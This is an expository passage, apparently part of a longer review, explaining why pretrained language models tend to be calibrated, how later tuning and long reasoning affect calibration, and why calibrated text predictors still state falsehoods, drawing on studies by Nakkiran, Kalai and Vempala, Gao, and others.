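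The remaining question is which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" answers rarer it has to start by changing its first token. Suppose it begins with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's" 40% and "Sydney" 10%, and half of the answers that begin with "It's" go on to name Canberra while the rest name Sydney. Canberra's total is 70%. To bring it down to 60%, the model has to reduce "Canberra" as a first word to about 43% and raise "It's" to 44% and "Sydney" to 13%. Then, if it has written "It's", it has to reduce "Canberra" as the next word from 50% to 39%. (This would make the loss worse on this particular question, since Canberra is right. It pays off on average over all the questions where the model is 70% confident.)

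The right change to each token's probability therefore depends on how likely the answer is to mean Canberra if it continues from that token. In Theorem 10, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to these likelihoods needs only a small extra calculation to turn its original probabilities into the adjusted ones. So a slightly larger network could represent the adjustment, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find it, which makes this step partly conjecture too.

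The account predicts that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed across different meanings. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. For example, a model that would answer "Canberra" seven times out of ten only needs some internal indication of that frequency before it generates the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues call this prediction a heuristic because it is based only on the start of the answer, while the theorem concerns every point in the answer. Researchers can test whether a model meets the condition without knowing the right answers.

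### Tests on open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families, including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths). Each prompt included five example questions with answers in the desired style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They measured semantic calibration from 50 sampled responses to each question, using another language model to group the responses where the wording varied.

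Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The loss argument can explain this, because a model that knows little can still be calibrated if its answers are widely spread. At least one model was an exception. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was poorly calibrated when it answered GSM8K questions in full sentences.

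Reasoning at length also broke calibration, making base models underconfident on maths problems. For example, a model might attempt a problem 50 times, reaching the correct answer, 72, in 30 attempts and various wrong answers in the other 20. Its confidence in 72, measured as the share of attempts that reach it, is only 60%. But if most problems look like this, the most common answer is almost always right, so 60% confidence goes with nearly 100% accuracy.

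In this example, 60% confidence is too low for the majority-vote answer but about right for a single attempt, which has a 60% chance of being correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why pretraining doesn't fix this. To make 72 more common, the model would have to raise the probability of the lines of reasoning that lead to 72, starting from the first word, and it usually can't identify them until it has done the arithmetic. Base models were calibrated on the same kinds of maths problem when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty of the subject isn't the cause.

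A more direct test measured how well models could predict their own answers. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the model's final answer to a GSM8K question without generating the reasoning. They trained it on the model's own sampled answers, including wrong ones, without labels showing which were right. When the add-on's predictions closely matched the distribution of the model's actual answers, the model tended to be well calibrated.

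This result supports the theory, but the test had only 15 data points, from five models answering in three styles. The poorly calibrated points all came from step-by-step reasoning, except one from the smallest model answering in full sentences. So the correlation mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and some other feature of long answers could explain it.

### What later training does to it

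The theory applies only to models trained with log loss or another proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The base and supervised versions, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO version. Many of the other chat models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

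The abstract's claim that reinforcement learning "systematically" breaks calibration goes further than the paper's theory, which removes the reason to expect calibration after such training but doesn't rule it out. The three-way comparison also covers only one family of models, and DPO learns from pairs of answers rather than from a separate reward for each answer the model produces.

Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, even though it uses log loss. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, covers 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Calibration improved in 104, and the improvement was statistically significant in 47. The results also varied considerably with the number of passes through the training examples. That fits the loss argument, because repeated passes over a small set of examples can improve the loss on those examples while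 making it worse on new ones. However, at least some of the results use a measure of how well confidence ranks answers, so they may partly reflect discrimination rather than calibration.

### Multiple choice, before and since

Researchers had already studied calibration on multiple-choice questions for years. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that models such as Google's T5 answered questions well, but their probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

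Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results from Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters, so the model only had to give a letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few example questions with answers.

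Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't help. This may be because "none of the above" is correct less often in ordinary exams than in the altered questions, so a model that had learned its usual frequency would underrate it. When asked instead whether a single answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

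Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect calibrated answers if the model couldn't see the options, because it could express the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues got around this by grouping answers by meaning. The two groups' results on model size also differ, since Nakkiran and colleagues found no sign that more capable base models were better calibrated. Perhaps small models can already answer in their own words but can't yet match an answer to a letter.

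In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the multiple-choice test on newer models. They compared six base models with their tuned versions, which had been trained further to work as chatbots. They also asked the models to state their confidence in each option as a percentage. The table gives the expected calibration error on MMLU, where lower is better.

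| Model | Base, from option probabilities | Tuned and in chat format, from option probabilities | Base, from stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

All six base models were better calibrated than their tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and calibration error by 13, and the chat format added almost 3 more points of error. The calibration error is measured over all four options, including those that are easy to rule out, so it may be lower than if it were measured only on the model's chosen answer. The comparison between base and tuned models is still fair and supports the loss argument on recent models, but it doesn't test the claim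 about meanings because each answer is a single letter.

Some researchers now use the calibration of base models to correct their tuned versions. *BaseCal* (2026) does this using questions without their correct answers. According to the paper, its corrections carried over to new sets of questions better than temperature scaling, a standard correction that researchers fit to answers marked right or wrong. This suggests that the base model's signals contain some reliable information about accuracy.

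### Where the argument stops

The theory predicts calibration only on the kind of data the model learned from. Base models learn from text of almost every kind, so Nakkiran and colleagues treat trivia and maths questions as parts of the training data. A model can be calibrated on each part if it can distinguish the parts. Suppose it is 70% confident on both history and chemistry questions, but right on 50% of the history and 90% of the chemistry. If the two subjects are equally common, its overall accuracy is 70%, so it looks calibrated. But because it can easily distinguish history from chemistry, it could still lower its loss by becoming less confident on history questions and more confident on chemistry questions.

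Trick questions that look like ordinary ones are a harder case. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to differ on it because its questions aren't typical of the training text, but they didn't test this. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but their models could see the answer options, and recognising the right answer may have been easier than recalling it.

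Good calibration over a whole set of questions can also hide failures within it. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), researchers used marked answers to correct a set of confidence scores until the calibration error over the full question set was negligible. But the scores' AUC, a measure of discrimination, didn't improve on the paper's contrast sets. This is unsurprising, because AUC depends on the order of the scores, which this type of correction doesn't reverse.

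The loss also rewards a model for matching what people write, even when they are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models' answers with official answer keys, so their good results suggest that what people write about trivia and simple maths mostly agrees with those keys. But even when the text is accurate, calibration doesn't prevent false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a calibrated base model will inevitably produce some.

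The theory is also limited to the probability of the model's most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their argument fails if the probabilities of all possible answers must be calibrated at once, because that would involve more adjustments than a model could learn from a realistic amount of text.

Calibration can also worsen over long passages of generated text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the log loss of base models on human writing with their entropy, the average log loss a model has on text it generates itself. The two are equal in a model that is calibrated in this sense, but in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, entropy rose further above the loss as the generated text got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already described this drift in much smaller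 models, including GPT-2.

On Wikipedia articles and short stories, large models drifted about as fast as small ones. At the scaling rate that Cao and colleagues' simplified theory predicts for stories, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Drift fell faster with model size on computer code, where rare tokens make up a smaller share of the text.

Pretraining seems to leave base models miscalibrated where correcting the next word's probabilities requires information about the rest of the text that is hard to get. The 2019 paper describes an adjustment that would fix the drift without making the log loss worse, but computing it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Cao and colleagues proved that if another model can predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be, there is an adjustment that needs less computation, though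 it is still impractical. This resembles the condition that Nakkiran and colleagues identified for answers to questions, where correcting the next word also requires information about the text that follows.

These models also may not have learned strictly from text alone. Developers call them base models, but Cao and colleagues note that the training details of the Qwen and Llama models aren't public, and suspect that newer families include a late stage of training on more carefully selected data. Recent web text may also contain answers written by chatbots already trained with feedback. Neither possibility would give the base model feedback on its own answers, but both could make its training text better for learning calibration than ordinary human writing.

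Even when a model is calibrated, someone has to read its confidence from its probabilities or estimate it from many samples. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether a model's stated confidence could become calibrated in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report discouraging results. The probabilities that their base models gave to answer options were much better calibrated than the percentages the models stated, with calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.10 compared with 0.17 to 0.52. When the researchers instead asked whether an option was correct and used the probability of the word "true", the errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.19.

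## Why does a calibrated text predictor still state falsehoods?

Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a woman whose birthday never appeared in its training text. The model has no reason to favour any date, so if it is calibrated, it gives each one a probability of about 1/365, which matches that date's chance of being right. But to answer, the model has to pick a date, which will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The answer will still be worded as a plain statement, such as "She was born on 7 March", just as it would be if the date had appeared in the training text a thousand times.

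The model's uncertainty shows only in how its answers vary. Fifty samples would contain about 47 different dates, but a user who gets one answer can't see that variation. Always giving the most probable date wouldn't help, because that date is no more likely to be right than the others.

Pretraining penalizes a model for hedging where the writer wouldn't. A writer who begins "She was born on" almost always knows the date and gives it. If a model that doesn't know the date spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days, its log loss on the writer's date is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it instead gives 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, the loss rises to about 10.5.

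Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 has had training beyond text prediction, so the example doesn't show that pretraining caused these errors.

### Counting what the text leaves out

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023, revised 2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala worked out how often a calibrated text predictor should be expected to state falsehoods. They start from the difference between predicting text and generating it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna" is making a useful prediction. But when a program generates such sentences on its own, naming a person, a meal, a restaurant and a day, they will almost always be made up.

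The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Sums aren't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers it has never seen.

Kalai and Vempala estimate how many arbitrary facts the training text leaves out using a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 100 famous people, with eight statements each, and the other 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the other 999 don't mention that person's birthday is 200 in 1,000. So the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new should be about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, and the share of statements that appear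 only once is the singleton rate (or "monofact" rate in the 2023 paper).

A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in its training data, because new birthdays make up about that share of the source. But it can't separate the true statements about these birthdays from the false ones, and there are 364 false ones for every true one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning in their example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

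The 20% singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the corpus above, two thirds of the people appear only once, but statements about them make up only 20% of the total. The predicted errors are about people who never appeared in the corpus, since a model with a perfect memory would get everyone who appears once right. The number of people who appear once is used only to estimate how often people who never appeared will come up.

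More text won't necessarily solve the problem. The 2023 paper notes that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave repeated facts appearing only once.

### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues later derived the result from a more general one, which compares generating text with a classification problem they call Is-It-Valid. In this problem, a classifier must distinguish valid statements from errors. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

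The result is that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. The factor of two has a simple explanation. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, so that each makes up 1/2,000 of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts one, the model must give that error a probability above 1/1,000, so it generates the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test.

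The classifier can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also assigns about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/1,000, so if possible errors far outnumber valid statements, the valid ones can make up very little of that 20%. Nearly all of it must go to errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the share of the test that the classifier got wrong.

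For a birthday the model has never seen, the threshold is 1/364 and the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true ones, which make up half of its test cases, so its misclassification rate is 50%. By the formula, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly its actual error rate of 364/365.

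This comparison also covers errors that better models can avoid, unlike errors about a birthday that was never in the training text. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that settles it is too far back. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, but a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

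### The theorem for arbitrary facts

In the setting of this theorem, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training data consists of *N* questions, each followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, any method of training a model on this data gives

error rate ≥ sr − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

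where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The table gives the size of each term for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples.

| Term | What it accounts for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| sr | Singleton rate: the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once | 20 points |
| 2/*E* | Probability the model may give to valid responses below the threshold | 0.5 points |
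| (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Luck in which examples and answers came up | 1.5 points |
| δ | Miscalibration | 0 if calibrated |

A calibrated model will get at least 18% of the questions wrong. With only a million examples, the allowance for luck grows to about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The 20% figure is therefore the expected result only for a very large corpus.

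To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues suppose that the answers to unseen questions are drawn at random after training ends. The training data don't depend on those answers, so drawing them later doesn't affect training. No architecture or training method can therefore do better than chance on them.

They also show that the bound can't be raised much. They describe a model that memorises every answer in its training data. When a question is new, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

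### Why abstaining breaks the calibration

δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that is above the threshold and the share of real text that is. As explained earlier, pretraining tends to keep this gap small. It can be zero even in a model that knows nothing.

A system that only gives answers it has memorised, and otherwise says "I don't know", makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a database of facts such as the chemical symbol for gold. Suppose such a system has memorised the birthdays in the corpus above. All of its output is above the threshold, because it gives each response with certainty. But 20% of real birthday statements contain a date to which the system assigns no probability. δ is therefore 20 points, which cancels the singleton rate, and the theorem no longer implies any errors.

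This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Pretraining pushes a base model to match the text, and later training can move it away from that match. (They argue that exams which reward guessing often prevent this from helping.)

The abstaining system is calibrated by the usual definition for a speaker, because it is certain whenever it answers and it is always right. It is "miscalibrated" only as a predictor of text, because it says "I don't know" where a writer would have given a date. The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* doesn't imply that a model has to become overconfident or underconfident to stop making things up, though the title can be read that way.

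Miscalibration doesn't prevent errors by itself. A model that gave 90% to 7 March for every unseen birthday would be badly miscalibrated, yet its answers would be wrong just as often. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this point under assumptions taken from the 2023 paper. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements that weren't in its training data. If it spreads this probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods, because they are much more common than truths. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, those are almost certainly false, because the model has no way to pick out the true ones. In their setting, a model is guaranteed to avoid falsehoods only if it never generates new statements.

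### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorems assume that the training data contains no errors, which is untrue of the web. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the data should only lead to more errors from the model, since base models also repeat falsehoods they have read. This reply is reasonable if the claim is only that models will make some errors, because the theorems show that even perfect data wouldn't prevent them.

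The 2025 theorem also assumes each fact can be written in only one way. In real text, "born on 7 March" and "her birthday is March 7th" state the same fact, so counting exact wordings would give too many singletons. Kalai and Vempala's version avoids this by defining calibration over facts instead of strings, but they acknowledge that this may be impractical to measure in a real model. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when facts can be worded in several ways, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

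The 2025 paper, unlike the earlier one, allows the training text to contain "I don't know". But a model that matches the text will output it only as often as writers do. If writers give a date for 95% of the people whose birthdays they discuss, the calibrated memoriser will abstain on 5% of questions about people it has never read about and make up a date for the other 95%.

Questions also have to come up as often as they do in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right if users mostly ask about obscure people, whose birthdays are more likely to be missing. But if they mostly ask about celebrities, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

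The bound is uninformative for true-or-false questions. Each has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/*E* is 2, and subtracting it makes the bound negative. The bound is useful only when a question has many plausible wrong answers.

Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since these usually appear more than once. They suggest that models may do this because their capacity is limited and they have to store a huge number of other facts too. They also concede that the messiness of real text might lower the error rate. For example, models might hallucinate less when each training document contains several facts.

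The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This works for birthdays, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that it leaves essentially no room for scientific discovery. A chemist who knows many materials can guess which untested formulas are plausible. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that have a reasonable chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should produce one falsehood from the frontier for every discovery, and if it is one in ten, the model should produce nine.

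Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the singleton rate, which is the share of training facts that appear only once. Higher singleton rates led to more correct new answers, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. So a high singleton rate isn't purely harmful, and a rule against saying anything new would also prevent these correct answers.

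### Testing the prediction

Researchers can't easily check the theorem on commercial models, because they rarely have access to the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead trained small models on data they controlled. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

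The direction fits the theorem, but the rise is only half as steep as the singleton rate alone would predict. The theorem allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns tested only its direction.

They also fine-tuned two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. In another test, they deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But in GPT-2, repetition near the end increased hallucinations, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8% to 10%.

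These mixed results support Das and Srivastava's point that miscalibration alone doesn't help. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model more likely to produce facts it has learned well. They measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular, so a model could lower its rate by writing more often about people it knew. That wouldn't help a user who asks about someone obscure. The study also isn't fully independent of the theory, because Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as Kalai and Vempala.

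In a smaller experiment with models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, Das and Srivastava found that the share of new text closely tracked the share that judges marked as hallucinated. But the judges, one human and four language models, were asked only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual claims.

### Adding caution to a calibrated model

A calibrated base model already provides much of the information needed to decide when to withhold an answer. Suppose a developer samples 50 answers to each question and shows the user the most common one only if its share of the samples is at least 75%. Nearly all the samples should agree on Einstein's birthday, so the user sees that date. For the woman whose birthday was never in the text, the samples will be scattered over dozens of dates, so the user sees "I don't know". If these shares are calibrated,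 at least about 75% of the answers users see will be right.

The developer's confidence threshold makes the answers more cautious without changing the model or improving its calibration. Log loss can't determine where to set that threshold. A pub quiz might need none, while a question about a drug dose might need 99%.

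## What does a model learn from other people's expressions of confidence and doubt?

A model might learn to express doubt in its own answers from text, because people often write "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure". Linguists call many of these phrases hedges, and to predict text well, a model has to learn when writers use them. But writers hedge when they are unsure themselves, and a model that imitates them may know more or less than they did.

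### Confident and doubtful prompts

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested how expressions of confidence and doubt affect a model's answers. After each trivia question, they wrote the start of an answer, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let the model finish the sentence. They tried 50 of these openings on 653 questions.

GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after openings that expressed doubt, and 40% of the time after openings that expressed certainty. On questions about capital cities, the gap was 17 points. Of five other OpenAI models tested the same way, only the smallest did slightly better after confident openings, and it was right less than 10% of the time either way. For GPT-4, the gap was about 3 points (82% and 79%).

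Verbs that take the truth of a statement for granted, such as "realize", caused most of the loss in accuracy. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of the capitals correctly, while many other openings led to perfect scores. Hardly anyone answers a quiz question with "We realize it's Paris", so some of this loss may come from the odd wording rather than from the confidence it expresses. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how predictable a phrase was, but a common phrase can still be a strange way to begin an answer.

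They base their own explanation on the Pile, a large collection of text that developers have used for pretraining. They counted how often people used certain phrases in its pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | In questions, per million words | In answers, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

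People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" when they don't know what the error is, and people who know the answer write "I think this should work for you" to be polite. Even "100%" often expresses doubt. In a sample of 100 uses, 22 were phrases like "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

So on these websites, a confident phrase is weak evidence that the writer needs help. A model that has learned this might assign more probability to worse answers after such a phrase. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it, because nobody trained a model on text with different counts to see whether the effect went away.

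Zhou and colleagues also tried openings with numbers, and found that GPT-3 was right only 57% of the time on TriviaQA after "I'm 90% sure it's". The researchers used this phrase with every question, including those the model couldn't answer, and adding "90%" can't supply missing knowledge. With no added words, GPT-3 got 63% of a larger set of TriviaQA questions right. The gap between 90% and 57% is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would use the phrase at the right times if it had the choice.

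### Do a model's own hedges match its confidence?

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) let models choose their own hedges and didn't require them to use words as people do. If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was about 90% confident, its users could learn to read the word that way.

The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama, on 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan prompted each model to hedge when it was uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged these figures over all the sentences containing a particular hedge. If a model's "probably" sentences had an average confidence of 70%,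 then "probably" meant 70% for that model on those questions.

The table shows how stable these meanings were in five of the models. The first two columns give the average error from using a hedge's meaning to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The last two show how consistently the model ranked its hedges from one set of questions to another, where 1 means the same order every time.

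| Model | Error, same kind of question | Error, different kind of question | Consistency of ranking, counting "no hedge" as a hedge | Consistency of ranking, real hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

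A hedge's meaning was fairly stable within one kind of question but less stable across kinds. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points within a kind to 26 points across kinds. The 26-point error exceeds the standard deviation of confidence levels among its hedges, which was at most 16 points within a typical set of questions. Someone who had learned what each of GPT-5's hedges means on one subject would therefore learn little from its hedges on another.

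Part of the reason is that the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on sets where a model was more accurate. For example, "probably" in an easy subject could express the same confidence as "almost certainly" in a hard one.

In most of these models, the ranking was consistent mainly because plain statements reliably went with higher confidence than hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the plain statements, the ranking became much less consistent in four of the five models. In those four, whether the model hedged indicated much more about its confidence than whether it chose "possibly" or "probably".

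This study measured whether a model's words match its own confidence, not whether that confidence matches its accuracy. It also can't isolate what the models learned from pretraining, because chatbots like GPT-5 had received further training and every model was prompted to hedge.

### Whose ignorance does a hedge report?

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, explained in a 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, why copying people would give a model the wrong amount of doubt. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what people did in recorded examples. Gao counts prompting a base model to act like a person as a version of the same thing. The argument has four premises:

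1. What people write, including whether they hedge, depends on what they know.
2. The model knows different things from the people who wrote its training text.
3. The text shows what people wrote, but not everything they knew when they wrote it.
4. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to what people wrote, based on the text so far.

It follows that the model learns how often people hedge in a given context, whether or not it could have answered the question itself.

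Suppose an adviser at a phone company takes calls with the customer's account open on her screen. About 60% of customers have a plan that covers calls from abroad. When customers ask whether theirs does, she looks at the screen and says either "Yes, you're covered" or "No, you aren't". She is always right and never needs to ask which plan they have.

A developer then trains a model on transcripts of her calls, which don't include the screen. If *z* stands for what was on the screen, the model's best prediction is

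P(reply | transcript) = Σ P(*z* | transcript) × P(reply | transcript, *z*)

where the sum is over the possible plans. The model should therefore give 60% to "Yes, you're covered" and 40% to "No, you aren't". As a prediction of the transcripts, this is perfectly calibrated. But generating a reply from these probabilities is equivalent to guessing what was on the screen and then speaking as if the guess were a fact. The model will be wrong 48% of the time, in the adviser's confident tone. It will also never ask which plan the customer has, because she never did.

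The title of Gao's post therefore refers to how sure the answers sound, and doesn't contradict the evidence that base models are calibrated.

The opposite error occurs when the model knows more than the person it imitates. It will ask for information it doesn't need, and ignore what it knows when it has to in order to match the person's poorer decisions. Gao thinks this is usually less dangerous, though it wastes resources and can make the model look less capable than it is. Differences in skill can cause both errors too. If people in the examples use a calculator whenever a sum has three digits, a model that is worse at arithmetic than they are will learn to use it too rarely, and a model that is better will learn to use it too often.

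In theory, a developer could prevent the problem by putting everything the person knew into the text the model sees. Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much unstated knowledge. And if the developer forgets to include something, the model guesses, and nothing in the output shows that it has guessed.

The harm from imitating writers' hedges depends on how much the model's knowledge differs from theirs. Suppose writers know the answers to 80 of 100 questions and hedge on the rest, while a model knows 60. If what the writers know is unrelated to what the model knows, a model that imitates them will hedge on about a fifth of the questions it could answer and a fifth of those it couldn't, so its hedges won't help a reader tell which answers to trust.

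But questions that are hard for the writers are often hard for the model too. If the 20 questions that the writers can't answer are all among the 40 that the model can't answer, then the model's own uncertainty helps it predict when a writer will hedge. A model trained to predict text will learn that connection. It could then learn to hedge on those 20 questions, and its hedges would be informative. But it would still answer the other 20 questions it can't answer correctly in the confident tone of writers who knew the answers. Imitation can therefore teach a model roughly where to express doubt, but the amount of doubt will fit what the writers can answer rather than what the model can.

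### Correct answers that teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to supervised fine-tuning in a 2023 talk described by The Decoder, a technology news site. He compared a pretrained model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that looks up facts in the graph and turns them into answers. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", the model already has that fact, so it mostly learns to answer from what it has stored. But suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", isn't in the graph. Although the example is correct, it teaches the model to give an answer even when it doesn't have the fact.

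People who write fine-tuning examples usually can't tell which facts the model has already learned. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, as they did with Alpaca. The small model would copy answers that depend on knowledge it lacks, and so learn to make things up more often.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. He separates three kinds of request: to summarize or translate a supplied text, to give facts from the model's own knowledge, and to invent something, such as a story. The argument concerns requests for facts.

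Goldberg sees two possible results when a training example contains a fact that the model doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but isn't much use, since developers want it to handle new questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knows one. He concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning for requests of this kind. A model that makes up answers will sometimes guess right, but over many graded answers it will score badly and learn to rely on what it knows or to decline.

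Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", but its central step is a prediction about how networks generalise. A model could learn to guess on some topics and hold back on others, or it could memorise most of the unknown answers and change little else. A later section describes experiments that have since tested this prediction by fine-tuning models on facts they didn't know.

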